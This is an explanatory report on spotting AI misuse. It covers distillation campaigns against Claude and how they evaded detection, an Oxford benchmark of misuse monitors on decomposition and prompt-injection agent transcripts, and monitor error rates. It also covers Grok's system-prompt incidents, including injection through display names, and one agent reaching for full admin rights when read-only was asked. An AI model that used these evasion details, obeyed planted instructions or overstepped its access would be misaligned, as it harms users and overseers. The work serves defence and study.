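In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher), keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce similar ones. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

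| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought | What Anthropic used to identify the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
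| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, in June 2026. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which an engineer using Claude at work could easily reach. Some accounts must have sent far more, but if the traffic was spread at all evenly, an alarm on heavy use by one account would have missed most of it.

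Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services that resell it. These services resemble the relays that sell access through stolen keys, but they run on accounts opened for the purpose. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

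Opening an account and issuing a key are control-plane operations, so the campaigns left tens of thousands of entries in the control-plane logs. Each entry recorded something any new customer does. The accounts were suspicious because of what they had in common, which a reviewer could find only by comparing them.

### Which signals gave the copying away

Anthropic published an example of the prompts it saw. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights based on real data and complete reasoning. A bank or a hospital could send the same prompt. Repetition is also normal, since applications send their system prompt with every request. Anthropic found it suspicious that variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all seeking the same narrow ability.

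The accounts also shared traits unrelated to the wording. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and used the same payment methods. Anthropic connected each campaign to a developer using network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases information from other companies that had seen the same activity. Payment details come from account records rather than requests, but a provider can also compare them without opening a conversation. Using this evidence still intruded on privacy, because the metadata led Anthropic to individual researchers.

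The content of the requests helped to show their purpose. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind that answer. This produces a chain of thought that another model can train on, and Anthropic has built a detector for such requests. Other prompts asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks these were probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Metadata could link the accounts to one another and to a company, but it couldn't show either of these purposes.

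Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider could see that switch in the request metadata. But many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch is informative mainly when thousands of supposedly unrelated accounts make it together.

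The two campaigns therefore call for different kinds of monitoring. The more of a spy's session a monitor read, the clearer it became that the harmless-looking jobs belonged to a break-in. In the copying campaign, everything one account had sent could look like the work of a diligent data analyst. Comparing many accounts could reveal the campaign, and software could do much of that comparison using times, addresses and payment details. Finding repeated prompts is more intrusive, because software has to process every customer's text, even if no person reads it.

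### Hiding the pattern

Copiers can also tamper with the metadata. In a joint advisory in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through cloud platforms and through aggregators, which offer many developers' models in one place and automatically obscure information about the user. The companies also used "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that get round geographic restrictions. When a provider blocked one route, the traffic automatically moved to another.

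If an aggregator has removed the user's details, the model's developer may see only that the requests came from the aggregator. Repeated wording in the prompts could still link the requests to each other, though a copier can vary the wording. The agencies also want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to share what they see, since a campaign spread across several of them may look small to each.

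Their other suggested signals are mostly about usage. One is an account that reaches its maximum usage immediately, when a normal customer would start slowly. Another is the ratio of usage to subscriptions, because a team sharing one premium subscription can use far more than one person plausibly would. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory, including similar registration details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. It also warns that such rules can wrongly flag a large business customer or a benchmarking project as a copier.

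That risk matters more because the agencies advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, for instance by giving less detailed reasoning, without telling them. A warning would prompt the copier to move to another route. As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers with no way to know. A customer whose account is suspended by mistake can at least appeal. The tactic may also fail against actual copiers, since the agencies report that the companies test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

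### The defence that everyone distils

Distillation itself is legal and common. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that leading developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and the US agencies also accept that it is useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as standard practice at talks with the US Commerce Department in July. They were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models.

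China's government also accuses the United States of a double standard. In July 2026, its commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over the material they trained on. These points weaken the idea that training on someone else's output is obviously theft, but they don't show that the accused companies kept to Anthropic's terms.

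None of the six accused companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations. Chen and Li (2026) wrote in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that the advisory contained no evidence. The advisory does specify which models each company used, but some of its details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic released it in September 2025. SecureWorld adds that the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is an inference without direct evidence of state direction.

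Sources also disagree about how much the copying helped. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

Misuse is hard to detect because it depends partly on what happens to the answers later, on computers the provider can't see. A company could send the same requests whether it wanted 100,000 answers to test its own product or to train a rival model. Small projects are even harder to recognise. AsiaOne describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models. At 200 questions a day, one account could collect 5,000 answers in 25 days, so there would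 be no network of accounts to find.

### Identity checks on customers

After finding the copying, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. These checks belong to the control plane because they determine who gets access, and a provider can carry them out before a customer sends any prompts.

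Identity checks mainly make accounts harder to replace. A proxy service that needs 20,000 accounts would have to find 20,000 convincing identities, and more each time the provider bans some. Verified names also help the provider notice when one person or company controls many accounts, and keep a banned customer from returning the next day.

Checks might also have hindered the spies, who claimed to work for security firms. A provider could have asked for proof before letting the model help with attacks. But even a genuine firm needs permission from the owner of each system it tests. To confirm that permission, the provider would have to compare the firm's agreement with the owner to the systems in the agent's tool calls, so it would still have to read content. A state-sponsored group may also be able to set up a company whose papers pass inspection.

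Resellers are a larger gap, because a check on the reseller confirms who holds the account but not who writes the prompts. The same problem arises with a legitimate aggregator that removes its users' details. On a cloud platform, the cloud company may know the customer while the model's developer does not. Pools of employees' accounts can also pass identity checks, because each employee could show a genuine passport. According to SecureWorld, the agencies found that StepFun organised its access around such pools and spread the work among the accounts.

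The checks also reduce the privacy of honest customers, who have to hand over documents, and the provider's collection of those documents is a target for thieves. Students and independent researchers may find it harder than large companies to prove who they are and why they need access. The checks also don't stop a stolen key from working, because it belongs to a customer whose identity the provider has already confirmed.

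## A test of 17 monitors on 6,200 agent transcripts

Once a customer has passed any identity checks, a provider can look for misuse in what the customer's agents do. The monitor is usually another AI model, because there is too much traffic for people to read. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi of the University of Oxford measured how well such monitors work by running 17 of them on about 6,200 agent transcripts they had assembled. The monitors had only data-plane evidence and no audit logs.

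The transcripts contain two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent, as the spies who used Claude did. In a prompt injection attack, the user is honest, but an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it as though the user had sent it.

### How the researchers made the transcripts

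For the divided attacks, the researchers took 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from an earlier dataset, DecomposedHarm. Each harmful task is a list of three to thirteen user requests, with no replies. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the agent's side of the conversation. It typically announced each step and then called tools from a fixed list of 25, which included web search, email and payments. No tools ran, so Gemma made up their results too. The researchers also made a harder version of each harmful transcript by inserting requests from a harmless task, with a 50% chance at each gap, so that the harmful steps were not always consecutive.

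The injection transcripts began as recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test in which agents handle email, banking, travel and Slack messages while attackers plant instructions in the tool results. The researchers cut each run off around the point where the planted instruction arrived, and Gemma wrote three endings. In two of them, the agent obeys the instruction, then either finishes the user's task or abandons it. In the third, it ignores the instruction and completes the user's task. This produced 1,881 harmful transcripts and 947 harmless ones.

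The harmless endings are a demanding control because they contain the same hostile text as the harmful ones, so a monitor can tell the two apart only by what the agent did next. The remaining 1,644 transcripts are copies of divided attacks in which the agent refuses partway through.

### When an alarm counts as timely

Most earlier tests gave a monitor credit for an alarm anywhere in a harmful transcript. An alarm that comes after an agent has emailed stolen data to an attacker can't bring the data back, so Pramod and colleagues also measured timing. They defined a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes with the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. An alarm is timely if

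E ≤ t* ≤ O_exec

where t* is the number of the message that sets off the monitor's first alarm, E is the message that opens the window, and O_exec is the tool call that closes it.

One of the transcripts follows a phishing attack over 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71.

| Message | What the agent does | An alarm here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Announces a search for a company's employee portal | Early |
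| 14 | Drafts an email designed to collect employees' passwords | Early |
| 25 | Announces that it will find employees' addresses and send the email | Timely (the window opens) |
| 32 | Sends the email | Timely |
| 41–44 | Collects the replies and saves the passwords | Timely |
| 51 | Logs in to the portal as an employee | Timely |
| 68 | Emails the company's financial data to the attacker | Timely (the window closes) |
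| 71 | Reports that the work is finished | Late |

The measure gives no credit for an alarm at message 14, on the grounds that a draft harms nobody until someone sends it, though many security teams would welcome the warning. It gives full credit for an alarm at message 67, by which time employees have given away their passwords and the agent has been inside the portal. It therefore shows whether an alarm came before the attacker's final goal, but not how much damage the alarm could have prevented.

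This window is 44 messages long, while the median is 10 for divided attacks and two for injections. Injection windows are short because the agent obeys the planted instruction almost at once.

### What the monitors read and judged

Fourteen of the monitors were general-purpose models with different prompts. The other three used guard models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. One used Qwen3Guard, and two used Llama Guard 4, each with its own list of forbidden content.

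The simplest monitor read only the agent's latest message and rated the action in it. Another read the whole conversation so far and rated how malicious the tasks were as a whole. A third read the same conversation but rated only the agent's latest action. A fourth called the model twice, first to pick out suspicious quotations and then to score the agent from those quotations and the user's first message. Nine used prompts from the DecomposedHarm researchers and read the user's messages and the tool results, but not the agent's replies. The last used a version of one of those prompts that added the agent's replies and asked about its latest action.

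The researchers put all the scores on a scale from 1 to 10 and took a transcript's highest score as its overall score. They compared monitors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

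An operator must also choose the score that triggers the alarm. The researchers allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, then measured how many harmful ones it caught and how many it caught in time. In symbols, they aimed to maximise P(E ≤ t* ≤ O_exec | harmful) while keeping P(any alarm | harmless) at or below 0.10.

These are the results for four of the monitors, with Gemma 4 as the model behind each:

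| Monitor | Divided attacks: AUC | Caught | Caught in time | Injections: AUC | Caught | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message, judging the action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation, judging the content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold | – |
| Whole conversation, judging the action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | Over 99% | 95% |
| Selected quotations, judging the agent | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | Over 99% | 90% |

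The first monitor did much worse on divided attacks because it read one message at a time. It missed 22% of them, while the monitors given the whole conversation missed 4 to 6%. Every transcript contains a complete attack, so the test doesn't cover attacks spread over several sessions, like the spies' attacks.

### Judging actions and judging content

The monitor that judged the content did barely better than chance on injections. The planted instruction looked just as malicious whether the agent followed it or ignored it. The monitor gave the top score to 63% of the harmless transcripts, so no threshold could keep its false alarms within the 10% limit.

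Most of the difference in performance came from changing what the monitor had to judge. When the researchers adapted one of the DecomposedHarm prompts to cover the agent's latest action, its AUC on injections rose from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma 4 and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6. Nine models ran both whole-conversation monitors on injections. The monitor that judged content had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.71, while the one that judged actions had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.99, with the lowest figure from the smallest model.

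The guard models did well on divided attacks, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93, but Llama Guard 4 fell to 0.80 on injections and Qwen3Guard fell to 0.63. The guard models check text against categories of harmful content, and none of the categories covers an agent obeying an instruction that its user never gave.

The test is a little hard on the content monitors, because a company would probably want to know that somebody had planted a hostile instruction in an employee's inbox, even if the agent ignored it. But if an alarm goes off whether or not the agent follows the instruction, the company can't learn from it whether the agent has done any harm.

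### Why so many alarms came early

The best monitor in the table caught half of the divided attacks in time. Late alarms were rare, and nearly all the lost credit came from alarms raised before the window opened. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these early alarms and judged 18 to be about preparation, such as drafting the phishing message or looking up a target's details. Two were about steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably late, and one was groundless. The content monitor also lost credit because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. Moving its alarms to the agent's next message raised its timely share from 17% to 41%.

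The poor timing figures therefore partly reflect a strict definition. But they are also inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the test results. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand using a separate set of harmless transcripts, the monitor that judged actions from the whole conversation caught 21% of divided attacks in time, instead of 43%. The lower figure is the better guide because an operator has to set the threshold in advance.

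Another problem was that monitors flagged many copies in which the agent refused. Even when the refusal came at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28 to 48% of these copies with most models, because of what the agent had done earlier. The whole-conversation content monitor flagged 82 to 99% with nearly every model. It usually scored the refusal itself at 8 or more out of 10, so a message declining to help with apparent fraud counted as further evidence of fraud.

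Pramod and colleagues treat these as false alarms because the agent was about to stop. A provider looking for customers to ban might not, since the customer did ask for something harmful. Which view is right depends on whether the monitor is meant to stop agents from acting or to find malicious customers, and the test measures only the first.

### Limits of generated transcripts

One model, Gemma, wrote every completion and every tool result, and it knew the attacker's goal when it wrote the divided attacks. It sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked, which could have given monitors a clue that real transcripts lack. Regenerating 50 transcripts without showing Gemma the goal hardly changed the content monitor's AUC on the first eight messages, which went from 0.885 to 0.881. The clue is therefore unlikely to explain the monitor's performance. However, real tools fail and return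 unexpected results in ways that a model may not imitate.

The timing labels for divided attacks also came from a model, Claude Opus 5. A second model labelled 40 of the same transcripts and chose exactly the same opening message in 27. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, so the researchers excluded those when calculating the shares of transcripts caught and caught in time.

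For a large service, the test's biggest gap is at low false-positive rates. The researchers evaluated the monitors for divided attacks on 525 harmless transcripts, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.19%. They also report that at a false-positive limit of 2%, Gemma's three main monitors had no usable threshold in five of the six pairings with the two attacks, because too many harmless transcripts received the top score.

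### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Because misuse is rare, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 10% will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and flags 10% of harmless ones. The monitor will raise 9 true alarms and 99,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 11,000 will be real. The table compares this with a lower false-positive rate, and with a company that reviews every edit to its content filters. All the figures are invented, including the assumed five minutes to review each case.

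| | Sessions, 10% false-positive rate | Sessions, 0.1% false-positive rate | One day's filter edits, all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Harmful | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Harmful cases sent to reviewers | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless cases sent to reviewers | 99,999 | About 1,000 | 199 |
| Share of reviewed cases that are harmful | 1 in 11,112 | 1 in 112 | 1 in 200 |
| Review time | 8,334 hours | 84 hours | 17 hours |

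At 0.1%, a small team could handle the alarms. The example assumes that the monitor still catches 90% of harmful sessions, although a stricter threshold usually catches fewer. Reviewers would also read about 1,000 innocent customers' sessions to find nine harmful ones.

The edits are easy to review mainly because there are so few of them. One malicious edit a day is also a high rate. If the company had only one a year, its reviewers would have to review 73,000 edits to find it.

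Reviewing every edit doesn't guarantee that anyone notices the bad one, either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. In each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product with the automated check, and testers approving commands in an unfamiliar project aren't security staff reviewing filter edits. Still, a queue of 200 nearly identical edits seems likely to tire reviewers in a similar way.

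### A monitor in daily use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for that automated check on real work. Like the better monitors in the Oxford test, the check judges what the agent does, and it reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the monitor to approve something, and the tool results, which might contain planted instructions. In the company's tests, including them made the monitor worse at catching actions that exceeded the agent's instructions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the monitor caught more of these actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

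The check has two stages. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. A slower second stage, which rechecks only what the first flagged, cut this to 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

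The 0.4% false-alarm rate is per tool call, not per session. If a harmless session contained 100 such calls and the errors were independent, it would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. That is tolerable here because most false alarms don't need human review. The agent receives the refusal and usually tries a safer way, and the system involves a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A monitor that sends every alarm to a human reviewer would need a much lower false-alarm rate.

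Monitoring tool calls can also stop changes to the control plane. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic says the check caught the mismatch. An audit log would have recorded the change only after it had taken effect.

### Tests of alerts on configuration changes

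No comparable test of control-plane alerts appears to have been published. Such a test would run the alerts on labelled harmful and harmless changes to an AI service and report how many harmful changes they detect at a fixed false-positive rate. Without one, the claim that configuration alerts are more accurate than conversation monitors rests on reasoning and individual cases.

The closest study is *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026), which used AWS audit logs from five organisations. The researchers, from the security company CrowdStrike, trained a model on about 57 days of each organisation's logs to learn which accounts normally use which resources. They then ran it on roughly the last three days of logs and compared it with a set of expert-written rules. A cloud security expert graded every alert.

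The model raised 1,066 alerts across the five organisations, and the expert judged that 942 of them (88%) posed no security risk. The rules raised 3,358 alerts, 98% of which posed no risk. Ten of the model's alerts were of medium severity or higher, compared with one of the rules' alerts. Most of the medium-severity alerts were about accounts that changed or deleted logging policies. Some thieves of cloud credentials similarly delete prompt logging. Low base rates evidently affect alerts on audit logs too, but the model raised about one an hour in most of the organisations, which is manageable.

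These figures can't be compared with the Oxford results. The logs covered all kinds of cloud activity, including ordinary use of stored files. The expert reviewed only events that one of the two methods had flagged, so nobody knows how many harmful events both methods missed.

In *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments*, Elsharkawy (2026) tested the narrower problem of how to rank permission changes for review when the text of the new policy is identical. Elsharkawy produced 207 usable pairs of identical changes in an AWS test account. One change in each pair was made in a normal setting and the other in a suspicious setting, for example after failed attempts to explore the account and without a second login factor. A model that used only the policy and its effective permissions gave both changes the same score. A model given details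 from the audit log ranked the suspicious change higher in 200 of the 207 pairs.

The correct priorities came from a formula based partly on how unusual the login was and when the activity took place, so the result shows that the model could reproduce the formula, not that it would catch real intruders. The model tended to give too low a priority to intruders who spaced out their actions, and too high a priority to administrators who did legitimate maintenance with unfamiliar tools.

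## Unauthorised edits to Grok's instructions

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI twice blamed the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok, on somebody who had changed its system prompt without permission. Grok replies publicly to posts on X and also answers users in private chats, so one new line in the system prompt can affect its answers to everyone. In a third episode, Grok praised Adolf Hitler after a code update that xAI did not call unauthorised.

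### February 2025: a line that users could read

In February 2025, X users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI let users read the prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the edit and blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk had no part in the change. The Decoder (2025) quotes him calling the edit "obviously not in line with our values". xAI reversed it after users complained.

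Babuschkin explained the employee's motive, but not how one person could change a public product alone. The episode is good evidence for monitoring configuration, because users could see what was wrong by reading one sentence of Grok's instructions. They would have struggled to work it out from Grok's answers, since an answer that leaves out a source looks much like any other.

### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

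At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began raising the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples, including questions about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service.

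Users noticed the replies on Wednesday afternoon, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW, and CNBC's reporters got similar replies using several accounts. By then the edit had been live for at least about six hours if CNBC meant Eastern time, or about nine if it meant Pacific time. Grok's answers had changed by Thursday morning. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone deleted many of the replies, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting an explanation late on Thursday.

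xAI called the edit "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy. The company could state the time of the edit, so it evidently had some record of the change. It did not disclose when its own staff noticed, what the new instruction said or, as WSVN notes, which employee was responsible. Gizmodo called the editor's identity "a real mystery".

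Grok's explanations were no substitute for the record. On Wednesday, users were getting replies from Grok that it appeared to have been instructed to address the topic. By Thursday, the replies were that it wasn't programmed to promote harmful ideologies. The first explanation turned out to be close to xAI's account, but at the time nobody outside the company could have known which to believe.

xAI also blamed the May edit when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial that month. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, refers to this explanation and asks about it. An instruction about South Africa would not obviously make a chatbot doubt the Holocaust. With the exact wording, researchers who had access to the model could have tested the explanation by running Grok with and without the instruction. Without it, they had to take xAI's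 word.

xAI promised three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, because the person responsible had bypassed the existing review process. It would also set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. The first two measures concern the control plane, while the third is data-plane monitoring.

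### What a log of prompt edits can catch

Control-plane monitoring is most effective against an insider who edits a system prompt. The edit changes the bot's behaviour for every user, but a single log entry can record it. A hypothetical entry for the May incident might show that a particular engineer's account added one sentence at 03:15, with no reviewer. An investigator could start from that entry instead of inferring the instruction from thousands of strange replies.

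Software could flag an edit that lacked approval before Grok had answered many questions, without having to analyse the edit's political content. The log would also show the investigator which account made the edit, though not necessarily who was using it. People who edit prompts must not be able to alter the log, or an insider could delete the entry along with the instruction.

None of this requires reading anyone's conversations. That advantage was small in May because the replies were public, but it would matter much more for an assistant that people use in private.

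### How two-person review and published prompts work

Two-person review prevents anyone from changing the live prompt alone. An engineer proposes new wording, and a colleague compares it with the old version and approves or rejects it. The deployment system accepts only versions that someone other than the author has approved. If the system doesn't enforce this rule, an employee can ignore it, as the one in February apparently did by not asking anyone.

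Companies often keep an emergency route for making changes without approval when a service is failing and no colleague is available. An insider can misuse that route, so each use should alert someone. A program can also compare the live prompt with the last approved version every few minutes and report any difference. It would raise false alarms over genuine emergency repairs, but whoever made them could quickly explain them.

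Two-person review fails if the two people collude or if the second approves without reading. An engineer who approves prompt edits all week could let dangerous ones through, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code did. An administrator who can change the review rule can also switch it off, so changes to the rule need their own log entry and a second approver.

Publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub lets outsiders do some of the checking. Each update appears as a commit, which shows when the change was made and which lines changed. In July 2025, for example, xAI added a line telling Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison could link to that change. He could also see that xAI later added "even when asked" to another new instruction, which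 told Grok not to search the web for information about its own identity.

However, readers see only what the company uploads. According to Willison, xAI updated its public files by hand, and an employee making an unauthorised edit would have no reason to upload it. Willison recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, which would publish unauthorised edits along with approved ones.

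### July 2025: instructions that were not in the public files

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI updated Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. On Tuesday 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the instruction the same day. Willison's best guess was that this line and another, which told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, had together caused the behaviour.

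xAI later gave a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its statement that an update to "an upstream code path" went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The code ran before the model received a post, and the update unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. xAI disabled the bot after 16 hours, or at about 3 p.m. on 8 July.

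xAI identified three harmful lines through ablation, which means removing parts of a system and checking whether its behaviour changes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. These instructions led Grok to join in when a thread already contained hate speech.

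Willison found that the instructions xAI blamed had not been in its published prompts. Someone who followed the public files closely would therefore have found a suspicious edit and blamed an instruction that was at most part of the cause. That instruction may have made matters worse, so xAI's account could be incomplete. xAI restored the instruction on 15 July, which suggests that the company did not consider it the main problem.

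| | February 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | A line in the system prompt | The prompt of the reply bot on X | Code that added old instructions |
| Who changed it, according to xAI | An employee who asked nobody | An unnamed person who got around review | No individual blamed |
| How outsiders noticed | They read the prompt | They saw strange replies | They saw antisemitic replies |
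| Would a log of edits to the prompt file show it? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

A log of code changes should contain the July update, with its author and time. But a reviewer might see only a change to how the program handled posts, without realising that it would revive instructions xAI had abandoned. A better record would contain the instructions as sent to the model, after all the code had run. To protect privacy, xAI would have to store them separately from the users' posts sent with them.

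### Approved edits, searches and training

Review also can't establish that an approved instruction is safe. xAI published the "politically incorrect" instruction as an official change, so an alarm for missing approvals would not have gone off. Two-person review guards against an employee acting alone, but a second signature is easy to get if the company's leaders want the edit. The company can test whether the wording is safe by running the new prompt on a fixed set of provocative questions before release. This requires reading the model's answers, but not any customer's conversations.

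Grok's behaviour could also change without an edit to its instructions. Soon after Grok 4's release in July 2025, users found that it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The Decoder (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the model, when asked what it thought, inferred that it should align with xAI or Musk. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme about its earlier "MechaHitler" outputs. A prompt log would show xAI's fix on 15 July but not what had gone wrong.

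Users can supply instructions too. In December 2024, Willison described research by Johann Rehberger showing that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. An attacker could therefore insert an instruction into the system prompt by using it as a display name. Rehberger had reported such problems to xAI, which closed the reports as "Informational". In August, IBTimes UK (2026) reported that text in user profiles had made Grok post offensive messages. A log of employees' edits would not have recorded these attacks.

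In another incident, in March 2026, X investigated racist and hateful posts that Grok had produced in response to user prompts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). If the prompts alone caused the posts, an investigator would have needed to look at the exchanges themselves.

Training is even harder to monitor from the control plane. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that Grok's toxic replies were unsurprising, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online text. Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, thought it credulous to blame the July episode on a prompt, because a small change of prompt couldn't push other companies' models that far. Bicking didn't test that comparison, but his objection is fair, because the instructions may have set off behaviour that training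 should have prevented. A deployment log would show when a new model went live, but not how training had changed its behaviour.

A monitor that reads a sample of replies can detect problems from any of these causes. In May, even a simple count of topics might have shown that answers about television and baseball kept mentioning South Africa. Such a monitor would have been slower than an alarm triggered by the edit, and it couldn't have identified the editor. In July, though, the problem was visible in the replies but probably not in a log of the prompt file.

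### Whether xAI kept its promises

The July episode is a partial test of the round-the-clock team. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. Even if it noticed them just before noon Pacific time, the bot stayed live for about three more hours. KEYT reported that xAI froze the account that evening but people could still talk to Grok in a private tab. It is unclear from xAI's statement whether the new team, an automated system or user complaints alerted the company.

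There is less evidence about the review of prompt edits. In their letter, the lawmakers asked xAI what checks it had added since May and whether the July update had followed a different process. The old instructions returned in that update, which means that any review failed to catch them, but doesn't prove that anyone skipped the review. In June 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company, alleging that it had fired Kim for raising safety concerns. Kim also alleged that xAI failed to prioritise safety while developing Grok (Syzov, 2026). This allegation doesn't establish whether a second person reviewed prompt edits.

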